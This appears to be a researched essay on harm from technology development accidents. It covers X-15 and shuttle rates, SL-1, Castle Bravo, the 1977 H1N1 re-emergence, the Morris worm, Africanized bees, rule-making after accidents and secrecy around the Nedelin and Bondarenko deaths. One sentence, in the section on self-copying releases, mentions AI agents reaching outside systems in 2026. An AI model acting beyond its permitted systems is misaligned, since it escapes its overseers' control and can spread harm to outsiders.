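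| Nuclear weapons | 11,000 (US) to 2 million (world) projected from fallout | 110,000 to 210,000 | fallout was mostly expected, not accidental | National Academies; Norwegian People's Aid |
| Passenger jets | at least 14; no full count | 29,955 | design faults found in early service | Boeing |
| Medicines | no full count | about 106,000 in US hospitals in 1994 | rare side effects appear only after approval | Lazarou and colleagues |

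| Technology | Rate in development | Rate in routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed spaceflight | one fatal flight in 169 (X-15) or 20 (SpaceShipTwo) | one in 66 (shuttle after July 1982) |
| Nuclear reactors | operating time unknown | 1.5 early deaths per 1,000 reactor-years |
| Nuclear weapons | about 4,000 projected deaths per atmospheric test | 55,000 to 105,000 deaths per bomb |
| Passenger jets | roughly one fatal crash in 22,000 flights | one in 1.5 million |
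| Medicines | below one death in 3,700 healthy volunteers; one in 48 children with cancer | one in 310 hospital patients |

The aircraft figures are the most reliable guide to how deaths divide between testing and routine use. They include hundreds of fatal accidents, so adding or reclassifying one crash would change them little. For reactors and the shuttle, one or two accidents account for almost all the deaths.

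A low share of deaths in development is weak evidence that the risk of a rare, very large accident is low. Suppose each new technology's test programme had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. Over 100 programmes, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, but there would be a 90 per cent chance that no such accident happened. If none did, a historian counting deaths would probably conclude that testing was fairly safe.

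The historian would need records from about 3,000 similar programmes to rule out such a risk by the 3/*n* rule, so counting more cases would not solve this problem quickly.

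## When the harm reached outsiders

Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test reached islanders and fishermen who had no part in the test. In contrast, most people hurt in the early reactor, spacecraft and drug accidents had taken on some of the risk themselves. Louis Slotin's accident irradiated him and seven others in the room. The SL-1 reactor accident killed its three operators. The Apollo 1 fire killed the three astronauts rehearsing in the spacecraft. The TGN1412 drug trial injured six men who had volunteered.

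The Bravo nuclear test reached outsiders because the explosion was enormous. In three other cases, people released something small that could multiply: a flu virus, a computer program and 26 colonies of bees.

### The 1977 influenza

H1N1 influenza infected people until 1957, when another type replaced it. In May 1977 Chinese scientists found H1N1 again in three places in the country's north-east. *Influenza in the USSR in 1977* (Zakstelskaja, Yakhno et al., 1978) reports that outbreaks began in the Soviet Far East in early November. The virus then spread around the world.

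The 1977 H1N1 flu mainly affected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to H1N1 before and were partly immune. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, it infected 3,280 cadets, or 76 per cent, within nine days. It was mild for a new epidemic strain. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) gives a death rate of roughly 5 per 100,000 people, compared with 6 for seasonal flu. That rate comes from American records. Applied to a world population of about 4.2 billion, it would mean some 200,000 deaths, but published estimates vary widely.

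The virus was almost the same as strains from around 1950. Rozo and Gronvall found only four differences among the 566 amino acids of one surface protein (though they also give the match as 98.4 per cent, which would mean about nine). Influenza viruses normally mutate at a steady rate, so the amount of genetic change roughly indicates how long a virus has been spreading. Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, compared the genetic change in many human flu viruses with the years they were collected. The 1977 virus and its descendants were missing about 27 years of the change seen in the others. The simplest explanation is that somebody had kept the virus in a freezer.

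A few researchers have looked for a natural explanation. Shortridge, Webster and colleagues (1979), in *Reappearance of H1N1 influenza virus in man*, found signs in the blood of poultry from China and Hong Kong that H1N1 might have survived in chickens. But they recovered no virus from the month-old chickens they tried to infect. A virus living in chickens should also have kept mutating. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* adds that one gene segment of the 1977 virus resembled a strain from 1947, so the virus was a mixture. Such mixtures can form in nature or in a laboratory, and this one would not explain the missing mutations.

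Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a horse disease that mosquitoes also carry to people, gives a better reason for caution. A 1995 outbreak infected at least 100,000 people. Investigators suspected a laboratory escape because the virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory was using. But from 2000, a nearly identical virus caused new outbreaks far from any laboratory that worked with it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that this virus had mutated about ten times more slowly than expected between 1995 and 2000. A virus can apparently stay almost unchanged outside a freezer, though nobody knows how, and nobody has seen human influenza do so.

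If the 1977 virus came from a freezer, it most likely got out through a vaccine trial, according to Rozo and Gronvall. Live flu vaccines contain a weakened virus that still multiplies. Weakening often leaves the virus unable to grow at higher temperatures, and many of the 1977 samples had this trait. Soviet researchers had given live flu vaccines to almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973, and Chinese researchers had also run trials.

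Researchers also had a reason to work on H1N1 vaccines. Early in 1976 a different H1N1 virus, from pigs, killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and other countries began work on H1N1 vaccines. On 7 April experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix strain, because they had heard that several investigators were planning to make such vaccines, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2005).

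The most direct evidence comes from a conversation between Peter Palese, one of the virologists who had identified the old strain, and Chi-Ming Chu, China's leading influenza expert. Citing Chu, Palese wrote in 2004 that the virus probably came from trials in the Far East in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Largely from this account and the timing, Burke and Schleunes conclude in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (2024) that fear of a pandemic led people to cause one.

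This evidence has gaps. Palese's account is second-hand, and Chu had helped write the 1978 Chinese report that Rozo and Gronvall cite for the laboratories' denial that they had recently worked with H1N1. Some of the 1977 samples grew normally at higher temperatures. The timing is also uncertain. In Discover's *Preparing for a Pandemic That Never Came Ended Up Setting Off Another*, Burke dates the first infections to April or May 1976, which would leave only weeks after Ford's announcement to organise a trial. Burke relies on data from Wertheim, who estimated that the virus had circulated for about a year before detection but warned that his method could only distinguish whole years. A release later in 1976 would fit the theory better.

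The virus may instead have escaped from a single laboratory. The WHO ruled this out in 1978 after asking the laboratories themselves. Rozo and Gronvall object that almost identical viruses turned up in three places at nearly the same time, but that objection is weak if the virus had already been spreading for months. Rozo and Gronvall also consider it unlikely that the virus was deliberately released as a weapon.

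*Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977* (2024) scored the outbreak on a checklist and gave it 37 points out of 60 for an unnatural origin. The paper describes this as a probability of 62 per cent, but the figure is the share of available points and depends on how the designers weighted the checklist.

Rozo and Gronvall cared about the difference between a vaccine trial and a laboratory accident because they were writing about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or transmissible to study them. The difference matters less for outsiders, because either way the virus would have come from work on a product or an experiment, and almost everyone who caught it had nothing to do with that work. The virus's descendants were still infecting people thirty years later.

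### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It got in by exploiting flaws in common network software and guessing weak passwords. Morris said he wanted to measure the size of the network, according to Radware's *Morris Worm*. But he started it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell, and *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) leaves open whether it was an experiment or vandalism. Morris meant the program to spread, but the overload that followed was an accident.

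The overload happened because the program copied itself onto computers that already had a copy. It asked each computer whether it had one and was supposed to move on if the answer was "yes". Morris worried that administrators would stop the program by making their computers always answer "yes", so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*.

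The one-in-seven exception slowed the program's growth but did not stop it. Suppose each copy contacts one infected computer an hour. The number of copies then grows by about a seventh each hour, doubling roughly every five hours until the computers slow to a crawl. With one in seventy, it would have doubled about every two days. Only a rule without exceptions would have held the program to one copy per computer, but administrators could have exploited that rule.

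Nobody counted the infected computers exactly. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) estimates that thousands of the network's more than 60,000 computers were infected. Orman estimates at least one in 20, or about 3,000, while Radware gives around 10 per cent, or 6,000. Administrators spent at least a day fighting the program, and the disruption lasted for many days. Teams at Berkeley and MIT took the program apart and sent out repairs by email and telephone, but some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and could not receive the emails. The same program would have hurt many more people ten years later. Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* notes that the internet had no commercial traffic at the time of the outbreak, so the damage fell on universities, government agencies and a few companies.

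### The Brazilian bees

European honeybees do poorly in the tropics. In 1956 the geneticist Warwick Kerr brought African queens to Brazil to breed a bee that would make more honey there. Kerr had official approval and the support of local beekeepers, according to Morse's *Killer Bees*. He knew that African bees were aggressive but expected crossbreeding to produce a gentler bee. EBSCO's *Killer Bees Invade the United States* reports that he collected 173 queens, fewer than a third survived the journey, and he chose 35 for breeding.

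In 1957, before the project was finished, 26 of the queen bees escaped with their swarms near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo. According to EBSCO, a careless beekeeper was to blame. Time gives the number of queens as 11, but Brandeburgo, Goncalves and Kerr give 26, and Kerr ran the project. The escaped males and the new queens mated with the European bees nearby, and their hybrid offspring spread. By about the late 1960s, Time was reporting that the bees had killed ten people and hundreds of cattle and horses. They reached Texas, more than 7,000 kilometres from Rio Claro, in 1990, having spread at an average of over 200 kilometres a year.

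The escape may not account for all of this. According to EBSCO, there is some evidence that people raised more queens from the remaining colonies and gave them to beekeepers, which would have let the hybrids spread from many places. Morse describes the hybrids as the basis of a successful Brazilian beekeeping industry, but the people they attacked had not agreed to the experiment.

### What decides how far harm spreads

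When the released material can't copy itself, the amount of energy or material released sets an upper limit on the harm. Bravo released nearly 500 million times as much energy as the SL-1 burst. Distance helps because a cloud thins as it travels. Bikini was remote too, but the planners had based the safe distance on a predicted cloud that was too narrow.

When the thing released can copy itself, the size of the first release matters much less than how many new copies each copy makes. This number works like the multiplication factor *k* in a chain reaction. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, one case becomes about 190,000 in the thirtieth round of infection, and for influenza thirty rounds take about three months. If each person infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. Distance protects people less because the copies do not weaken as they travel, and it hardly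 matters on a computer network. AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026 also travelled over networks.

Early detection can push that number below 1. In 2003 and 2004, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS, a severe lung disease. The Singapore student had 84 known contacts, and none of them fell ill. In Beijing a student infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined 747 people, and the outbreak ended at 11 cases, seven of them outside the laboratory. Dhawan and colleagues also credit the summer season. But knowing about an escape is not enough if nobody can reverse it, as with the bees.

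| Escape | Carried by | Copied itself | What limited it | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1, 1961 | wind | no | building, dilution | no significant exposure |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | high winds | no | evacuation after two days | islanders and a fishing crew |
| Beijing SARS, 2004 | people | yes | quarantine | seven cases, one death |
| Influenza, 1977 | people | yes | existing immunity | people worldwide |
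| Morris worm, 1988 | network | yes | software repairs | about 3,000 to 6,000 computers |
| Brazilian bees, 1957 | flight and mating | yes | little | people across much of the Americas |

SL-1 is a useful test of these factors because the burst was small, nothing released could copy itself, the site was remote and the alarm was immediate. About 80 curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Idaho National Laboratory reports that a cloud of it drifted south towards Atomic City, a small town, but was too dilute by then to affect anyone's health. Ground contamination was negligible beyond the reactor yard. The highest dose any rescuer received was 27 roentgens, according to *The Health Physics Aspects of the SL-1 Accident*.

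The outcome would probably have been mild for neighbours even at a less remote site. Atomic Insights estimates that more than 99.99 per cent of the fission products stayed in the building. A later Atomic Insights article reports that the iodine leaked out slowly, with about 50 of the 80 curies escaping between 6 and 30 January. The distance would have mattered more if the burst had broken the building open, but the roof stayed in place.

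### What a handful of cases can show

These cases show that development accidents can harm outsiders, even when the escape is small. Neither the cases nor official investigations can show how often this happens.

Dhawan and colleagues found 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, and 56 of them (80 per cent) led to cases in the community. That percentage overstates how often leaks reach the public, because nearly all releases inside a laboratory end there, and these are rarely included in historical lists. In 2010 alone, American laboratories handling the most dangerous germs and toxins reported 96 releases inside their facilities, as Furmanski (2015) notes in *The 1977 H1N1 influenza virus reemergence demonstrated gain-of-function hazards*.

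Dhawan and colleagues chose the seven cases they studied closely because earlier researchers had published a lot about them, which favours large and strange outbreaks. They then looked for features that the seven shared, such as an unusual strain, but did not check how often natural outbreaks have the same features. For the 1977 flu, the unusual strain is also the main reason for suspecting a laboratory. At least four of the seven began with established production, not development. In one of these, a licensed polio vaccine that contained live virus paralysed 164 people in 1955, some of them relatives or neighbours of the vaccinated children.

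A record with no accidents can also mislead. American laboratories working with the most dangerous germs reported no accidental viral infections from 2004 to 2010. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, apply the 3/*n* rule to such a record. Under this rule, if no infections occur in *n* laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per laboratory-year, the upper 95% confidence limit. They add that laboratories around the world usually under-report infections.

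Near misses can go uncounted just as easily. In 2005, as part of a routine quality check, a supplier accidentally sent live H2N2 influenza to laboratories in 18 countries. That type of influenza had not circulated among people since 1968. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed, so a count of outbreaks would leave the episode out.

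## Safety rules that followed and how long they took

New safety rules followed most of the best-known test-phase accidents. An organisation could change its own practice in weeks or months, but agreeing on a rule that bound other organisations or countries sometimes took about ten years. The delays in the table run from the date of the accident.

| Accident | What changed | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
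| Slotin, May 1946 | Los Alamos stopped assembling critical masses by hand | 1946 | short |
| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | larger Danger Area | 1954 | weeks |
| | Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | nine years |
| SL-1, January 1961 | promise that one rod could not start a reactor | June 1961 | five months |
| | general design criteria | proposed 1967, adopted 1971 | six and ten years |
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | pure-oxygen tests classed as hazardous | by January 1968 | up to a year |
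| | first crewed Apollo flight | October 1968 | 20 months |
| TGN1412, March 2006 | Duff report | December 2006 | nine months |
| | first European guideline | 2007 | over a year |
| BIA 10-2474, January 2016 | new French rules | March 2016 | two months |
| | revised European guideline | July 2017 | 18 months |

### Los Alamos and NASA

Los Alamos stopped hand assembly only after its second fatal accident. It could then act quickly because its own managers controlled the work and remote-controlled machines could make the same measurements. But the change did not apply to other laboratories, where such deaths continued until 1997.

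NASA also made most of its new rules for itself. By January 1968 it had classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. It also set up an Office of Flight Safety, independent of the office that ran the flights, and required emergency training for test staff and rescue equipment on the launch pad. The Senate committee that reviewed these changes thought the strict limits on combustible material in the cabin mattered most.

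The new quick-opening hatch was still in development. NASA saved some time because the next version of the spacecraft, Block II, already included many of the changes the Review Board wanted. NASA also promised that no crew would fly until the astronauts were completely satisfied. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968.

### The stuck-rod rule

The Atomic Energy Commission's first response to SL-1 was almost as quick. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath*, the commission immediately asked the operators of all 47 licensed American reactors about their shutdown procedures and control equipment, and it tightened some licences. It told the managers of its own reactors to check their shutdown margins and to allow maintenance only under fully qualified supervisors. At congressional hearings in June 1961, Commissioner Robert Wilson said future reactors would be designed so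 that moving a single control rod could not make them critical. He also wanted independent groups to review every reactor periodically, which nobody had done for SL-1.

Reactors must now stay subcritical with their most powerful control rod fully withdrawn and the others in place. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's encyclopaedia entry *SL-1事故* (2012) attributes this rule to the SL-1 accident. SL-1 would not have met it, because lifting the central rod alone could make the reactor critical.

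The Atomic Energy Commission took much longer to write general rules for power plants. It published a proposal in July 1967 and adopted a revised version in 1971. Its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* require control systems to work "with appropriate margin for malfunctions such as stuck rods", which is vaguer than Wilson's promise. Another criterion limits how far and how fast an accident may raise the multiplication factor *k*. Designers must consider the ejection of a control rod, which the BORAX-I and SPERT-I teams had staged.

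The ten-year delay probably mattered less than it seems, because the Commission licensed each plant separately and could insist on the principle before it became a regulation. The Commission also admitted that the criteria were incomplete. It had not yet worked out, for example, how designers should guard against duplicate safety systems failing at the same time.

### The Duff report

When the TGN1412 trial took place, Britain's regulator had only recently gained legal power over such trials. *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* notes that the earliest stage of trials in people came under legal regulation in Britain only in May 2004, when the country put a European directive into effect. Until then, clinics had relied on voluntary guidelines that the industry first issued in 1970.

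After the London trial, the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, appointed a panel under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine at Sheffield. The panel published an interim report in July 2006. Drug companies had issued their own guidelines a day earlier, and The Pharma Letter's *UK experts' clinical trial report released* (2006) found the two sets of advice very similar, especially on the first dose. The final report came out that December and made 22 recommendations, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006).

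The panel's main practical advice was to stagger the doses of drugs like TGN1412, starting with one person, as Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports. The panel also wanted companies to talk to the regulator before applying for a trial and to share their results, and regulators to have access to independent experts. Lawyers for the six injured men welcomed the interim report, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. A critic quoted in Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* objected that the panel had studied the science but not the conduct of the trial. The first European guideline followed in 2007.

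### Why the test ban took nine years

After Castle Bravo the United States enlarged the Danger Area within weeks, and the task force fired the five remaining shots in the series. The old area covered about 50,000 square miles, and Los Alamos National Laboratory estimates that Bravo's fallout covered 7,000, so the boundary's location had been more of a problem than its size. A larger zone could keep fishing boats farther away, but the people of Rongelap still depended on a correct forecast or a prompt evacuation.

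A treaty was harder to reach because governments needed tests to develop new weapons, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give them up for long while the other might continue. Both countries stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and both had started again by the end of 1961. In August 1963 they and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests remained legal, so the three countries could continue to develop weapons. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

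Los Alamos National Laboratory says the public outcry over Bravo "contributed to" the treaty. That is probably fair, but nobody can measure the contribution because so much else happened in the nine years between the two, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Governments could also dispute whether fallout had harmed people, because doctors cannot distinguish a cancer caused by fallout from any other cancer. By contrast, nobody seriously doubted what had injured the six men in London.

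The world knew about Bravo's victims, the islanders and the Japanese crew, within two months, but this did not produce a quick ban, and the United States continued testing. Published inquiries seem to have helped in the other cases, because the Apollo and Duff reports listed changes for officials to make. Bravo had no comparable public inquiry.

The time each rule took may have depended most on how much it restricted the work. Los Alamos could continue its experiments by remote control, NASA could still go to the Moon, and drug companies could still run trials. The test ban was the only one of these rules that prohibited the dangerous activity itself, and it did so only in part. But six accidents are too few to separate this from other causes, because the quick rules also came in cases where a single body was responsible and the deaths or injuries were undisputed.

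### Whether stricter rules would have prevented the death at Rennes

The trial of BIA 10-2474 killed a volunteer about nine years after the first European guideline. Bial, the drug's developer, said that the French experts had found no breach of the current rules, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The company had an interest in saying so, but the experts did reach that conclusion. Their *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), published by the French medicines agency ANSM, says that the trial followed the rules but not their spirit, and warns against "the supremacy of rules over common sense". ANSM had authorised the trial. The committee says it worked independently of the agency, but judging the authorisation was outside its task.

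The 2007 guideline had two gaps that mattered at Rennes. Eddleston, Cohen and Webb (2016) point out in *Implications of the BIA‐102474‐101 study for review of first‐into‐human clinical trials* that it recommended staggered dosing for high-risk drugs. The French committee agreed that BIA 10-2474 was not high-risk. According to Jung and colleagues, the rules had also concentrated on finding a safe starting dose for single-dose trials. That addressed what went wrong in London, where the first dose caused the harm, but the Rennes volunteers fell ill during repeated dosing.

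The French authorities introduced new rules in March 2016, before their committee had finished its report. The European Medicines Agency's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) took longer because it went through public consultation, and it came into effect in February 2018. It covers repeated doses as well as first doses, and three of its provisions relate directly to what went wrong.

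Under the guideline, clinics should give the drug to one person in each group before the rest, including in groups that take repeated doses. How long they wait depends on what is known about the drug. At Rennes, only a wait of about a week would have helped.

Clinics should also review the results from one group before dosing the next. When the Rennes volunteers started on 50 milligrams a day, the latest blood measurements came from the group taking 10. The French committee thought this made it almost impossible to adjust the dose in time. But the missing results might have looked reassuring, because the 20-milligram group had suffered no serious harm and the drug began to build up disproportionately in the blood only at some dose between 40 and 100 milligrams.

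The third provision is a maximum dose, which should take account of the point where the drug fully blocks its target and a higher dose can do no further good. This would have been the most useful protection if the clinic had used the right data. Results in monkeys suggested that a person would need 10 to 40 milligrams for a complete block, but in the volunteers 5 milligrams was almost enough. A limit based on the monkey results could have been as high as 40 milligrams, close to the 50 milligrams that did the harm, while a limit based on the volunteers' results would have been about 5 milligrams. Under the guideline, companies should consider changing the planned doses when human results differ substantially from predictions. They may also go above the effective range if they can justify it scientifically, so a company might still have argued for 50 milligrams.

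The French committee's first recommendation was that companies should show that a drug is likely to work before they give it to people. This rule would have stopped the trial earlier. Bial summarised its laboratory and animal studies of BIA 10-2474 in 63 pages, and fewer than two of them dealt with whether the drug would work for its apparent purpose. In the animal tests it was clearly less effective than the comparison drug. It was also unselective, blocking other enzymes at no more than 100 times the concentration that blocked its target, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar Pfizer drug. Even without knowing how BIA 10-2474 would cause harm, anyone could have seen from these figures that the volunteers were taking a risk for very little.

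### How much the 2017 revision changed

Reports from people who run and approve trials suggest that the revision changed practice modestly. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in the field, of whom 125 replied. About 74 per cent reported at most minor changes in how they chose a starting dose, and 68 per cent reported little or no change in their rules for stopping a trial. Yet more than 90 per cent thought the revision as a whole was a marked change. Most respondents were experienced and worked for companies that run or sponsor trials, so they may already have been more careful than average, and they had some reason to describe their old methods as adequate.

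An official at the British regulator told the same meeting that the revision had made no noticeable difference to the applications it received or approved. Britain still allowed clinics to skip dosing one person first if they could justify it.

David Jones, a toxicologist at the British regulator, warned that another tragedy remained possible as long as some developers did not regard a drug's intended effect as harmful, even when it was too strong (Reijntjes, Albayaty and colleagues, 2018, *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*). His warning fits the London accident better than the one in Rennes, where the most likely cause was the drug's effect on something other than its target. The revised guideline put more weight on understanding how a drug works but did not ask for more laboratory or animal data.

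Such disasters are so rare that the accident record will not show for a long time whether the revision made trials safer. Europe had two in ten years, among thousands of first-in-human trials. At an underlying rate of one per decade, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be 37 per cent if the new rules did nothing and 61 per cent if they halved the risk.

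## Accidents kept secret and what that cost

People can learn from an accident only if they hear about it. In the 1950s and 1960s the American and Soviet governments concealed important facts about accidents in their weapons and space programmes, and some of those facts came out decades later. Drug companies have also withheld data after trials went wrong, usually for commercial reasons.

### What the public heard about Castle Bravo

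Before the Castle Bravo test, the US government had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific in 1954. On 5 March, four days after the explosion, the Atomic Energy Commission's head of information circulated a draft statement for use only if journalists asked. Salisbury wrote in *Draft AEC-DOD Statement* (1954) that some of the people evacuated from Rongelap had experienced headaches and nausea, and that doctors had not finished checking them for radiation illness.

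The Commission's press release of 11 March called the test routine and the evacuation a planned precaution, although the planners had meant to avoid evacuating anyone. It said that everyone was well and nobody had burns, and it left out the headaches and nausea. Probably nobody did have burns yet, because fallout on the skin usually takes about two weeks to cause them. About 40 people from Rongelap later developed burns, mainly on the scalp and neck, and about 30 lost patches of hair.

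The secret came out when the Lucky Dragon reached Japan on 14 March. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, falsely claimed that the boat had been inside the Danger Area. American specialists went to Japan and offered to help treat the crew, but for security reasons would not tell the Japanese doctors what the radioactive ash contained. According to the National Security Archive, the doctors publicly asked how to remove radioactive strontium from bone marrow, and the American embassy angrily demanded that Japan's government correct the doctors' statements. It is unclear whether the information would have changed the men's treatment, since doctors had no good way to remove strontium from bone.

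Secrecy did not protect the bomb's design for long either. Japan had no atomic secrecy law, and the composition of the fallout soon became public there. A reader of Wellerstein's blog notes that the physicist Joseph Rotblat used samples from the boat to figure out how the bomb worked. Rotblat published his explanation in 1955.

The Commission published the extent of the fallout in February 1955, more than eleven months after the test. *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Strauss, 1955) described a cigar-shaped area stretching about 220 miles downwind and covering about 7,000 square miles. It estimated that, if people had stayed outdoors without protection for 36 hours, the fallout would have threatened the lives of nearly everyone up to 140 miles away, about half the people at 160 miles and 5 to 10 per cent at 190 miles.

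Strauss later maintained that the Commission had disclosed everything it knew in March 1954 and the rest in February 1955. The omission of the islanders' symptoms is evidence against this claim. Kunkle and Ristvet also reproduce a fallout map made several days after the explosion, so the Commission could have published a rough estimate much sooner. In his defence, any early map would have been uncertain. The fallout missed the rafts meant to measure it, and later reconstructions by different agencies vary greatly in length and width. Wellerstein attributes the Commission's misleading statements partly to honest ignorance and partly to a wish to seem in control.

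The delay kept practical advice from people who might have needed it. According to the 1955 report, sheltering in an ordinary basement would cut the radiation to about a tenth, and washing off the particles would greatly reduce the danger. An early public warning might have helped the Lucky Dragon's crew, who spent two weeks sailing home on a contaminated boat, though the Americans did not know the boat was there and the crew might not have heard a broadcast. The islanders had to file claims within a year of the accident, so they had only about two weeks to use the report in a claim. They received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

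Officials also kept information from one another. In July 1954 the State Department learned that an American cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and decided not to tell its embassy in Tokyo. That December, Strauss told the Secretary of State that the islanders had left "immediately" after the test, although they had waited two days. The government declassified some documents about the Marshall Islands in the 1990s and reclassified them early in the next decade, which still hinders historians.

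### The Nedelin disaster

On 24 October 1960 a prototype of the R-16, a Soviet long-range missile, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, about half an hour before its planned first launch. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, a reconstruction from memoirs and declassified documents, attributes much of the danger to haste. Nedelin and the missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, wanted a successful launch before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November.

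The launch team fuelled the missile on 23 October with poisonous propellants that ignited on contact with each other, and had no procedure for draining it. A wiring fault then opened the wrong seals and let propellant into the engine lines, so the missile had to fly within two days. Safety rules required all non-essential people to leave before fuelling, but about 150 people stayed. Nedelin sat within 20 metres of the missile, and the officers responsible for the rules were his subordinates.

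The next evening, technicians noticed that a switch that starts the missile's systems in sequence was in the wrong position. They reset it after the missile's batteries were on. As the switch moved, it opened a valve that started the second-stage engine, and the flame burned through the fuel tank below. About 250 people were near the missile. An official list gave 74 deaths at the pad and 49 people injured, of whom 16 later died. Searchers found two more bodies outside the site, bringing the total to 92.

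Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. Officials also refused at first to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors, and told the doctors only after several requests.

Foreign intelligence agencies were harder to mislead. The CIA had no evidence of a plane crash that day, and an Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion with 100 deaths that December. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* describes a secret 1965 CIA report that correctly identified the missile using aerial photographs, flights between the range and a missile factory, and signs of an explosion on the right date.

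The Soviet press first admitted the 1960 launch-pad disaster in April 1989, when the magazine *Ogonyok* published an account without an exact death toll, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. Until then, Western estimates had relied on rumours, including the spy Oleg Penkovsky's claim that 300 people had died.

The missile programme learned from the accident despite the secrecy. A government commission found the fault in the control system within days and recommended more tests and better safety measures, and the R-16 later entered service. The people at the pad already had a rule that would have saved most of those who died, so secrecy does not explain the deaths. The US Air Force enforced rules of this kind, and nobody was hurt when one of its Titan I missiles exploded in December 1960.

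### Valentin Bondarenko

Five months after the R-16 explosion, a fire killed Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old cosmonaut trainee. On 23 March 1961 he was finishing a ten-day isolation exercise in a pressure chamber with extra oxygen. After removing some medical sensors, he cleaned his skin with cotton soaked in alcohol and threw the cotton away without looking. It landed on a hot plate, and his clothes caught fire. Pressure inside the chamber held the hatch shut for several minutes while the doctor outside let the gas escape. Bondarenko died eight hours later. *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) relies mainly on a later article in the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* for this account.

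Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space less than three weeks after Valentin Bondarenko died in a fire. The Soviet government kept the death secret, and a cosmonaut's 1977 book described "young Valentin" without mentioning that he had died. Two Soviet émigrés published garbled accounts in 1982 and 1984, but *Izvestia* did not name him until April 1986, 25 years after the fire.

Meanwhile, people invented worse stories. By 1973 Oberg had collected about a dozen rumours of lost cosmonauts, including one whose spacecraft had supposedly vanished into deep space. He investigated them and concluded that every claim of a death in flight was baseless. But he had also noticed that Soviet publishers had removed some trainees from group photographs, so he knew the government was hiding something.

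### Whether the news would have saved the Apollo 1 crew

Oberg suggests that knowing about Bondarenko's death might have been enough to prevent the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. Both fires started in oxygen-rich spaces that contained flammable material and had no quick way out. Volunteers had escaped fires in three American tests of spacecraft atmospheres, so learning that a man had died behind a hatch held shut by pressure might have made the danger clearer to NASA.

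The counterargument is that NASA had already failed to act on the American chamber fires. In *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, Charles counts at least seven of them. One killed two Navy divers in 1965, though their chamber was at 8.6 atmospheres and was unrelated to spaceflight. Charles also notes that NASA was slow to copy Soviet safety measures even when they were public. After three cosmonauts died in 1971 when their cabin lost pressure, Soviet crews began wearing pressure suits for launch and landing. NASA did not require similar suits on the space shuttle until after the Challenger disaster of 1986.

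Charles's case is stronger, although ignoring seven fires does not prove that NASA would have ignored an eighth. The cause of Bondarenko's fire also weakens Oberg's claim, because a fire that began with alcohol and a hot plate would not have shaken NASA's belief that its own cabin had no source of ignition. An American scientist's 1964 warning about pure oxygen on the launch pad fit NASA's situation more closely than Bondarenko's death did. At most, news of his death would probably have strengthened the position of engineers who were already worried.

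Oberg gives a better example of how Soviet secrecy harmed NASA. In March 1965 Alexei Leonov nearly died during the first spacewalk because he had trouble holding on and moving around outside the spacecraft. Soviet officials described the spacewalk as effortless. According to Oberg, NASA therefore underestimated the difficulty and nearly lost an astronaut in mid-1966. By then NASA had carried out only one spacewalk, so it had much less evidence about spacewalks than about oxygen fires.

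### Confidential data after the Rennes trial

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep trial data confidential. A competitor could use the results, and in a small trial a volunteer's medical record could identify him. But secrecy can make it hard for other researchers to tell whether their own volunteers are in danger.

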